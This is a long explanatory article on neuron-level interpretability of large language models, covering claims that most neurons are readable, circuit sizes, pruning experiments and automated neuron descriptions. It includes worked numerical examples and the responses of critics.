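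Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the percentages, which he says he included because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number. They depend on several choices, the largest being how weak a firing can be and still count. One neuron in the essay responds most strongly to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump. Another responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period. An auditor who looks only at strong firings would find one function in each neuron, while one who includes weaker firings would find a function with offshoots, or perhaps two related functions.

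There is also more than one way to choose which firings an explanation must cover. Suppose a pole fires a million times, with a maximum of 20, and only 1,000 of those firings are above 10. Counting everything above half the maximum gives 1,000 firings to explain. Counting the top 3% gives 30,000, of which 29,000 are below 10. The same pole could easily pass one test and fail the other. Percentiles are more common, but Cammarata opposes a single standard for all neurons and would rather use the range of activations that each one has learned. That may suit a careful study of one neuron, but it makes it harder for an outsider to reproduce a percentage of readable neurons.

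A neuron that fires on two closely related idioms in different languages could be counted as having one job or two. Cammarata doesn't think much depends on which. He cares more about why the idioms share a neuron, and he is more confident about that. Judging by strong firings in the small samples he has examined closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

Errors in the tools can also make neurons look harder to interpret than they are. The audit tool listed some functions for the Titanic neuron that seemed unrelated, but closer inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool had used only the text before each firing, so it missed the connection. When people check apparent failures more carefully than apparent successes, it is hard to know whether corrections mostly show neurons to be easier to interpret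 than they looked, because a description that seems to fit can also be wrong.

### Grouping a neuron's firings into modes

The companion paper takes a different approach, grouping a neuron's firings by the neuron's role in the computation and treating similarity between the texts as secondary. Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on how an observer divides up concepts, and that seemingly unrelated responses may turn out to have something in common once we know what the network uses them for. A mode is a group of firings in which the neuron plays the same role.

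The method finds a neuron's modes by tracing the subcircuits the neuron takes part in, meaning the upstream neurons that drive it and the downstream neurons that use its output. It identifies the neuron's function from these subcircuits and then clusters them, so that each cluster corresponds to a mode.

This kind of tracing is possible because each part of the model adds its output to the residual stream. Apart from the effect of the rescaling step, the dot product g·x is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each earlier part. For example, a hypothetical neuron might raise the score of the token "Jordan", with two earlier neurons contributing most of the g·x value that opens its gate.

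| Passage about | From a "Middle East" neuron | From a "basketball" neuron | From everything else | g·x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks in Amman | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| A river and its west bank | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| The 1998 NBA finals | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| A brand of sneakers | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

The gate values are similar, but the causes fall into two groups, so a program that clustered the rows would find two modes. Clustering by effects might produce only one, because the neuron makes "Jordan" more likely in all four passages. The number of modes depends on how much weight the method gives to causes and effects, and on how similar two subcircuits must be to share a cluster. People still have to make those choices, but a program can then apply them to every neuron more consistently than a person judging by intuition which things are related.

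Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all the causal importance. The rest had a few modes that they could interpret. These results concern strong firings, on which the model depends most. They still call some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

They also describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes. A study could easily miss a mode like this. If it accounted for one firing in 1,000, a random sample of 100 firings would contain no example of it about 90% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 firings to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A neuron with one dominant mode is therefore easy to summarize on average, but the summary may fail on the passages where a rare mode is active.

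The paper includes random-direction baselines, which are important because annotators found patterns for 82% of random directions in BERT. If random mixtures of neurons also had one or two tidy modes each, the tidiness would come from the method and would be weak evidence about neurons. Tigges and colleagues conclude from their work on modes that neurons are atomic units of computation.

### Several inputs, one output

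Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by checking whether what a neuron adds to the residual stream contains unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The "John" neuron shows how this fits with the older evidence. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but it adds the name "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel. Because a neuron's output vector is fixed, there is some reason to expect its output to be simpler than the range of inputs that activate it. Describing the output may therefore be more useful to someone who wants to know how a neuron affects the model's answer.

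Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes descriptions more useful, since a reader doesn't need a separate set for each layer. When they studied how models recall facts, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

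So a fact can be spread over many neurons while each neuron remains readable. In that case, people can interpret the individual neurons but can't find the fact by looking up a single one.

### Superposition in the residual stream

If most neurons are readable, the compression that superposition was supposed to explain may happen elsewhere. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that it happens in the residual stream, where models use nearly perpendicular directions to store extra features.

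The need for compression is much greater in the residual stream than in an MLP layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons all write to a vector of 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. The attention layers also write to this vector. An MLP layer has 14,336 neurons, which gives it three and a half times as many dimensions as the stream.

Interference between features in the residual stream can be tolerable. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in magnitude. If the stream contains 100 other features, each of strength 1 and in a random direction, a neuron that reads one feature will also pick up noise of about √100/64, or 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. With 1,000 other features, the noise is about 0.49, nearly half the signal.

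Linsefors thinks that superposition in the MLP neurons as well would create too much noise. A network might use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but probably wouldn't gain enough to make this worthwhile. One piece of evidence from a trained model is that VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's parameters into components, finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the layers held many more features than neurons, one would expect VPD to find more active components than neurons.

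Most of the argument is about what would be efficient, and it draws on Linsefors's work with toy models. It applies to well-trained networks at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need compression anywhere. Training also may not find the most efficient arrangement. Still, the argument leads to a definite prediction about where the mixing should be, and the three phrase neurons for "social security" count against it because each also fired on many unrelated phrases. However, Gurnee and colleagues found those neurons in an early layer of an older, ungated model.

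Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), researchers at Anthropic, hold a different view. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they take it as established that neurons are polysemantic and that each activation contributes to several features in a way that depends on context. They worry more about a problem that would remain even if units were perfectly readable. Units in different layers communicate through the residual stream, and because the stream has too few dimensions, some units will appear to be connected when the connection does nothing useful. They call these connections interference weights.

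The connection from one neuron to the gate of a later one is the dot product of the first neuron's w with the second neuron's g. Suppose the first writes "Ireland" and the second detects chess openings. Their dot product won't be exactly zero, and might be fairly large by accident. If texts about Ireland and texts about chess openings never overlap, removing the connection wouldn't improve the model's predictions, so training may leave it in place. Someone tracing the weights would then see a link between Ireland and chess that the model never uses. Anthropic researchers saw a similar effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens because the connected features were never active together.

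Linsefors and Turner's group disagree about neurons, but both expect compression in the residual stream. If they are right about the stream, people could understand clean neurons individually but not reliably tell how they connect. The subcircuits in the companion paper are one way around this problem, because they show what drove a neuron on particular passages rather than what might drive it in principle.

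### How other researchers responded

The 26,000-word essay got an unusual amount of attention for a post about neurons. An OpenAI researcher who writes as roon called it an important moment in the history of science, but others were much less impressed. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, gives the views of three critics, who all object more to what people might conclude from the essay than to its account of any particular neuron.

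Chris Potts of Stanford University said in October that the post is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. The companion paper, which reports measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had not yet come out, so the charge that the post is a hunch is now somewhat weaker. His second criticism still holds, because readable neurons are a starting point for explaining a model's behavior and most of that work still has to be done.

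Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right if most of a model's inner workings consist of the ways poles combine to produce an answer. Cammarata's figure is the share of poles with one main job, and researchers can know a pole's job without knowing how it combines with thousands of others.

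Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked with Gurnee on sparse probing, found the essay interesting but saw no great reason in it to change one's view of interpretability as a whole. International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports a sharper complaint from Nanda, that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. The complaint has some merit. A pole that fires on the Titanic, on other voyages and on steam engines can count as having one main job, but a reader who took that job to be detecting the Titanic would often be wrong about when it fires.

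Cammarata conceded part of the point. According to *Media Monitor*, he said that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news has limits and is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. He and Hilton disagree about something close to that last question.

Experiments with people have also found other units easier to read than neurons, at least in vision models. Colin and colleagues tested 481 people on the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16, and Dey and colleagues studied AlexNet. These networks date from 2012 to 2015, and Cammarata would expect many of their neurons to be hard to read because of their architectures. ResNet50 fits his account less well, because it introduced the residual connections that made deep networks much easier to train. All three networks classify images and lack the gated neurons of a modern language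 model, so these experiments don't show whether Cammarata is right about Qwen3-32B.

They do address a question that his percentages leave open. Even if 90% of poles have one main job, people might find some other unit easier to read, and only a comparison can show that. Hundreds of ordinary participants are also a better guide to whether people can read neurons than a few specialists.

The results may also depend on the choice of text. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed the two Goodfire publications but asked which prompts and documents their results came from. Neurons that are readable on ordinary web text might be less readable on unfamiliar material. testingthewaters suggested trying patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, random gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behavior, system prompts, and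 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The user also proposed, as a standard, that an explanation of a model's behavior should tell a person more than reading the prompt would.

The request is fair because the evidence from BERT showed that a neuron's apparent meaning can change completely between corpora. Modes might reduce the problem if a neuron keeps the same role when the text changes, but that would need testing on the unusual text.

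*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) raised a more technical doubt about mixture-of-experts models. The neurons in an expert run only on the tokens that the router sends there. If the router sends an expert mostly computer code, its neurons will seem selective for code even if they would fire on many other things. The paper tested this in two such models by sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting.

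inneratom-ai had not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model in the companion paper, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. Nor would the problem affect Qwen3-32B, which has no router. For that model the open question is whether other people would arrive at anything like 90%, and the group plans a labeling study to find out.

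## How many neurons does it take to account for one output?

Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a person could explain why a model produced a particular word only if few neurons mattered to that word. Researchers have counted the neurons that matter in two ways. Some switch off as many neurons as they can on each token of ordinary text while the model still predicts about as well as before. By this test, a model needs tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons on each token. Others look for the smallest set of neurons that produces one narrow behavior, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and this set can be as small as one or two hundred neurons.

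### Tracing one behavior to its neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons behind several narrow behaviors of Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher score than "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs a singular verb. Each sentence is paired with a version that switches the subject between singular and plural, so "The parents" is paired with "The parent".

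The direct method would be to ablate each neuron in turn and see how the gap between the two verbs' scores changes. But with 458,752 neurons, a six-token input involves about 2.75 million separate activations, and each would need its own run of the model. Arora and colleagues estimated the effects with gradients instead. The gradient for a neuron is the amount by which the gap changes per unit of change in the neuron's activation, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all neurons at once. The procedure has four steps:

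1. Run the model on both sentences of a pair and record every activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5.7 on "The parents" and 0.7 on "The parent", a difference of 5.
2. Compute the gradient of the gap for that neuron. Suppose it is 0.04.
3. Multiply the two. The neuron's attribution score is 5 × 0.04, so it contributes an estimated 0.2 to the gap.
4. Average the scores over 300 pairs of sentences, rank the neurons, and keep the top k. These neurons are the circuit.

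The gradient gives an exact estimate only for a very small change, but this activation changed by 5. If the effect levels off as the activation rises, the estimate will be wrong. The usual remedy, called integrated gradients, moves the activation from 0.7 to 5.7 in small steps and averages the gradients. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which took ten backward passes. The method is also known to be noisy in deep networks.

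A method called RelP gave better results and needs only one pass. RelP holds some of the model's nonlinear parts fixed at their values for the given sentence: the rescaling factor, the attention weights, and part of the SiLU function. In the neuron from the first worked example, with g·x = 3 and u·x = 2, RelP treats SiLU(3) as 0.953 × 3 and keeps the 0.953 constant. The activation is then 0.953 × (g·x) × (u·x), or about 5.7. Multiplying each dot product by its gradient gives 5.7 for both g·x and u·x, so the total is twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradients at this point so that the two contributions add up to the activation.

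RelP fixes the attention weights, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect on which tokens the model attends to. But Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose the neurons. They then tested each circuit in the unaltered model, where a circuit that lacked important neurons should do badly.

### The subject-verb circuit

In the test, they ablated all the neurons outside the circuit, setting each to its average over a dataset. They scored the result with two measures. If G is the gap between the two verbs' scores, then

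faithfulness = (G with only the circuit intact − G with all neurons ablated) / (G in the full model − G with all neurons ablated)

completeness = (G with only the circuit ablated − G with all neurons ablated) / (G in the full model − G with all neurons ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose G is 4 in the full model and 0.5 with every neuron ablated. If the circuit alone gives a G of 3.65, its faithfulness is 3.15/3.5, or 0.9. If ablating the circuit leaves a G of 0.85, its completeness is 0.35/3.5, or 0.1. Faithfulness alone would miss a backup, since a circuit could produce the right verb by itself while the other neurons could also produce it without the circuit.

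About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and with about 200 both measures were nearly perfect on sentences not used to choose the circuit. This count treats the same neuron on two different tokens as two neurons. For instance, a larger circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" includes neuron 12,056 in layer 19 three times, on the subject, on "near" and on the last noun. Counted this way, a circuit of 200 contains about one in 14,000 of the activations in a six-token sentence.

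The larger circuit, with 500 members, also has an order that a person can follow. The important neurons on the subject and the word after it are mostly in the middle layers and represent whether the noun is singular or plural. One of them fires on plural nouns in several languages. Those on the last word before the verb are mostly in the final layers and represent whether the coming verb should be singular or plural.

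A circuit of 200 neurons still accounts for only part of the output. The ablated neurons keep their average values, so they continue to supply whatever the sentences in the dataset have in common. If all those sentences lead up to a verb, the circuit doesn't have to represent that a verb comes next, only whether it is singular or plural. The attention layers also keep running, and they carry information from the subject to the end of the sentence.

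We can also identify the neurons without knowing how they connect. When Arora and colleagues removed connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to hold faithfulness above 80%.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Researchers who trace circuits have mostly used SAE units because circuits made of neurons seemed to be much larger. Arora and colleagues attribute part of this impression to earlier studies' use of the MLP layer's output, the vector of 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Each number is a sum over all 14,336 neurons in the layer, and there is no particular reason for it to mean anything alone. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

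With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits of the same quality, but RelP closed the gap. The SAEs came from a public collection for Llama 3.1 8B and had eight units for each dimension of the vector they reconstructed, or about 32,800 per layer. SAE circuits could also include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra member, an unexplained remainder that neuron circuits don't have.

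The result was similar in two Gemma 2 models, where neurons were competitive with SAEs of two sizes. It also held when the researchers chose the circuit without the partner sentences, by comparing each activation with zero. This matters because someone explaining an arbitrary output usually has no matched sentence to compare it with.

This comparison covers only the number of units, so it doesn't show that neurons are as readable as SAE units. But it removes one reason to prefer SAEs. When a neuron circuit is no larger than an SAE circuit, the SAE is worth the extra work only if people understand its units better.

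### Capitals, sums and opposites

Agreement is a choice between two forms of a verb, so it may be unusually easy to isolate. Arora and colleagues also traced multi-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They kept each neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257 neurons.

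From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin". The groups matched the steps that Anthropic researchers had found in a Claude model by using cross-layer transcoders, a relative of SAEs. To check the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Every group except the "state" group could change the model's top answer in a way that fitted its supposed role.

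The interventions are better evidence than the match with Claude, because anyone who picks 23 of 257 neurons by their descriptions, with six categories already in mind, has a good chance of filling those categories. The other 234 neurons also passed the threshold, and someone who read only the 23 descriptions would not know what the rest contribute.

Changing the activation of a single neuron, neuron 8,079 in layer 23, to some multiple between zero and twice its normal value switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the dataset's 50 questions. Few behaviors are likely to depend this heavily on one neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

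For addition, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that mattered only when the answer ended in a particular digit. For each digit, they scored each neuron by the chance that its attribution was higher on a random sum ending in that digit than on a random sum ending in another. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and scores near 0 or 1 both show a strong link. Each of the ten digits had at least one neuron that scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, and the best neuron for answers ending in 1 scored 0.999.

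With so many neurons to search, some will fit almost any pattern by accident. To check for this, the researchers looked for patterns that should not be there. The remainder after dividing by 3 or 7 helps little in writing down a sum in base 10, and scores for these remainders stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The neurons for last digits are therefore very unlikely to be accidents, but their automated descriptions mostly mention things like dates, numbers or the word "and", and leave out the arithmetic.

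The last example shows how much the number can vary with the task. When asked for the opposites of six words in nine languages, the model used hundreds of neurons specific to a language and tens specific to a word or a property such as temperature. The researchers found no neuron that stood for "opposite" in general, and none that controlled the output language alone. They acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

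### Pruning the model on every token

All of these circuits start from a behavior that someone selected, but pruning does not require selecting one. Tigges and colleagues pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by ranking the neurons in the chosen experts by activation strength, separately for each token and layer, and keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 (7.8%). The loss rose by 2.9%.

The 7.8% excludes the shared expert in each layer, which the experiment left untouched. inneratom-ai included it and found that the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, which implies a shared expert of roughly 500 neurons per layer. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert could also be dropped, the model needed 12% for the same rise in loss, or about 550 neurons per layer, compared with 320 in the original figure.

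To see how the number changes with model size, the same group fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per description, a person would need 79 hours to read the descriptions for one token in the largest model.

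| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons kept per token | Growth in neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

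The number of neurons needed rises with model size in every family, though more slowly than the number of parameters. Other factors matter too, since the 2-billion-parameter Granite model needs more neurons than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Part of the rise may also come from the test. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount, which makes the test stricter for them.

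In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in the share using a different method. To study how much computation a model could skip to save time, they kept only enough of the strongest activations to make up a chosen fraction of a layer's total. They then found the point at which the model still had 99% of its original accuracy on nine sets of test questions. Larger models in the Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5 families could generally do without a larger share of their activations.

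If the largest models follow the pattern, accounting for one output will take far more neurons than anyone could read. Kimi K3 runs about 5.1 million neurons on each token, and 12% of those would be about 600,000.

### What a 2.9% rise in loss can hide

A 2.9% rise in loss can come from a large change on a few tokens, because loss is an average of −ln(p) over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct one. Suppose the average is 2.0, so that a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. If the increase were spread evenly, the model would give each correct token about 6% less probability than before, and few users would notice. But the average would rise by the same amount if 99% of tokens were unaffected and the loss on the remaining 1% rose by 5.8. On those tokens, a correct answer that used to have a probability of 90% would now have less than 0.3%, and one such token can ruin the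 result of a long calculation.

The damage from pruning seems to be uneven. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the share of activations a model could lose varied substantially between question sets. Tigges and colleagues devote part of their paper to restoring reasoning with double-negative activations, which are usually small. This suggests that pruning by strength had removed something reasoning needed, even though the average loss barely changed. Pruning can also worsen performance on unusual prompts without changing the average loss if the test text contains no such prompts, and testingthewaters argues that interpretability is supposed to catch unexpected behavior.

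A small rise in loss can also cancel the benefit of a lot of training. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) noted, in discussing SAEs, that going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth of the computation.

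Converting the pruning result in the same way requires some assumptions. If 1.7 of the loss of 2.0 comes from unpredictability in the text, which no model can remove, and the other 0.3 shrinks by 10% each time the training computation doubles, then reversing the 0.058 increase would take about 1.7 doublings. The pruned model would therefore predict about as well as one trained with a third of the computation. Other assumptions would give a different fraction, but a 2.9% rise in loss is not the same as losing 2.9% of what the model has learned.

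### Why the two numbers are compatible

In the pruning test, OLMo 7B needs 105,000 neurons per token and Granite 8B needs 170,000. Both models are close in size to Llama-3.1-8B. Over a six-token sentence, these counts add up to about 630,000 and 1 million neurons, compared with 200 for subject-verb agreement. The gap is so large because a model has to do very different amounts of work in the two tests.

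| | Pruning | Circuit for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must still do | Predict every next token in ordinary text | Prefer one form of a verb to the other |
| Value of an ablated neuron | Zero | Its average over a dataset |
| Basis for ranking neurons | Strength of activation | Estimated effect on the two verbs' scores |

To predict ordinary text, a model must track the topic, language, grammar, tone and much else, and prepare information for use at later tokens. If 500 separate computations each used 200 neurons on a token, with no overlap, the total would be 100,000 neurons. So a model could be made entirely of small circuits and still need a very large number of neurons on every token.

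Differences in how methods ablate neurons widen the gap. Some neurons do much the same thing on every input. Arora and colleagues found 12 that appeared in the circuits for every dataset, on many tokens, and left them out of their case studies because neurons that are always active don't seem informative about a particular task. Replacing such a neuron's activation with its average does almost no damage, but setting it to zero could do serious damage, so a pruned model may have to keep the neuron.

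Pruning may also keep neurons that have little effect on the output. Even a strong activation has a small effect if the neuron's output vector w is short or points in a direction that has little effect on later layers. Ranking neurons by estimated effect might therefore achieve the same loss with fewer of them, so the pruning figures are an upper limit on the number that general prediction requires. Nobody yet knows how far below that limit the true number is.

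How many neurons a person needs to examine depends on the question. A few hundred may be enough to explain why a model wrote "are" instead of "is", because that question concerns a single contrast. An auditor who wants to rule out anything unexpected has no contrast to start from, and any of the hundreds of thousands of neurons active on a token might matter.

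## How does a model write a description of a neuron in a single pass?

An auditor who might need to look up any neuron in a model needs descriptions of all of them in advance, so each description has to take little compute. The approach that takes the least is a single pass, in which the describer reads examples for one neuron and writes a description without running any experiments. Most current methods change one part of the version that Bills and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2023.

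### The 2023 procedure

For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and record the neuron's activation on every token. Keep the five excerpts that contain the highest activations.
2. Set negative activations to zero, scale the rest to run from 0 to 10, and round them to whole numbers.
3. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its number beside it, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
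4. Give GPT-4 only the description and some new excerpts, and ask it to predict a number from 0 to 10 for each token. A model in this role is called the simulator.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the simulation score.

Step 2 does little harm in GPT-2, but it would erase one of the two poles of a SwiGLU neuron, so later methods describe each pole separately.

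Suppose the describer has written "the word 'stop'", and the simulator has to predict the activations on "We can't stop laughing". In this example, each word counts as one token.

| | We | can't | stop | laughing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Real minus mean | −2.25 | −2.25 | 5.75 | −1.25 | |
| Simulated minus mean | −2.5 | −1.5 | 6.5 | −2.5 | |

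To get the correlation, multiply the last two rows token by token and add the results, which gives 49.5. The squares of the third row add up to 44.75 and those of the fourth to 57. The score is then

49.5 / √(44.75 × 57) = 49.5 / 50.5 = 0.98

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction unrelated to the real activations scores about 0. Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in the real activations that the simulated ones account for, after the best possible rescaling. A score of 0.8 therefore means 64% of the variation, and a score of 0.15 means about 2%.

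### What the score leaves out

The score of 0.98 comes entirely from one token. On the other three tokens, the real activations are 0, 0 and 1 and the simulated ones are 0, 1 and 0, which gives a correlation of −0.5. A description can get every weak activation wrong and still score well if it gets the strong ones right.

A correlation also doesn't depend on scale. If the simulator had predicted 5, 5.5, 9.5 and 5, the score would still be 0.98, even though a neuron with those activations would be fairly active on every word.

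The choice of test excerpts matters more than either of these. Most neurons fire rarely, so the real activations may be zero throughout five random excerpts, which leaves the correlation undefined. Bills and colleagues therefore also computed a "top-and-random" score, on five excerpts where the neuron fires strongly and five random ones. This ensures that there are activations to predict, but makes overly broad descriptions hard to catch.

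Leo Gao, a member of the team, found a neuron that responds to "stop" in phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". On the top-activating excerpts, a simulator given the description "the word 'stop'" would make nearly perfect predictions. It would wrongly predict that the neuron fires on "the bus stop", but five random excerpts are unlikely to include that phrase. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, uses a similar example to show that the score is biased toward recall, the share of a neuron's firings that a description covers. The score is much less sensitive to precision, the share of inputs matching the description that make the neuron fire.

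Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, calculated how often random excerpts can miss an error in a description. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong about 2001. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the wrong description can get a perfect score. Huang's group also found high error rates in practice when they retested 300 of the highest-scoring OpenAI descriptions.

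The score doesn't measure whether a neuron has one meaning either. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a description with no length limit can list five unrelated triggers and score as well as a description of a single concept. High simulation scores therefore only weakly support Cammarata's claim that most poles have one main job.

Bills and colleagues had a stricter test, the ablation score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones inside the running model:

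ablation score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations / change in output with the neuron's mean activation)

The changes are differences between the altered and the normal model's next-token probabilities. If using the mean shifts the output by 0.010 on average and using the simulated activations shifts it by 0.004, the ablation score is 0.6. The test takes a lot of computation, so the team used correlation for most of the work after finding it a reasonable substitute.

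A simulator could also reward descriptions that work for reasons no person would understand. To check for this, the team asked people to compare descriptions. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that people preferred the ones with higher scores.

### The results for GPT-2

OpenAI described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but most of the descriptions were poor, with an average score of 0.151. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Huang's group counted about 1,700 neurons with descriptions scoring that high in the released data, which is only 0.6% of the total.

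Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply as the subject model grew, which was a bad sign for a method meant for the largest models. A low score can mean that the describer missed the pattern or that the neuron has no pattern a short text could capture, and the score alone doesn't show which. But people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, so at least some of the low scores came from GPT-4 missing the pattern.

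More capable describers wrote better descriptions, though Atkinson and Feucht note that the improvement with size was slow. Neurons were easier to describe in subject models trained with a different activation function. Scores also rose when GPT-4 had to check its descriptions for mistakes. It proposed texts that might be counterexamples, the team ran them through GPT-2, and GPT-4 revised the description based on the activations. For the "can't stop" neuron, a sentence about a bus stop would produce little activation, so GPT-4 could narrow the description.

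The most striking improvement came from describing directions in a layer's activations instead of single neurons. The team started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, and adjusted the direction so that its activations more closely matched those simulated from the description. Repeating these two steps in layer 10 produced directions with an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This fits the view that concepts are spread over many neurons. But the search adjusted each direction to raise its score, so it would have found directions that are easy to simulate whether or not the model uses them.

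Researchers still use the 2023 procedure. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page offers the original prompt with newer describers such as GPT-4o, and *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) uses the simulation score to measure how interpretable a model's neurons are.

### How to show a neuron to a describer

A list of tokens with a number after each one is hard for a person to read, and apparently for a model too. It also takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) compared the list with four simpler formats. One showed the plain excerpt followed by the tokens that activated the neuron most strongly. Another put square brackets around those tokens in the text. The other two combined these approaches, and one also included activation values for the strongest tokens.

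| Format | Tokens per prompt | Score with GPT-3.5 | Score with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token with its activation | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Text, then a list of the strongest tokens | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| Text with the strongest tokens in brackets | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| Brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Brackets and list, with activation values | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 |

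On randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons, the plain list of strongest tokens raised the average score by 30% when GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions. When GPT-4 wrote them, the format made no significant difference to the score, so the main gain was that the prompts cost less than half as much.

Averages can hide bad mistakes on individual neurons. The project page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* shows GPT-4's descriptions of a neuron that fires on the letters "amy" at the end of words. GPT-4 described the neuron correctly with four of the formats, but with brackets alone it wrote "adjectives related to texture", presumably because the excerpts contained words like "creamy". The wrong description would fit many of the same examples, and someone who read only the description would have no reason to doubt it.

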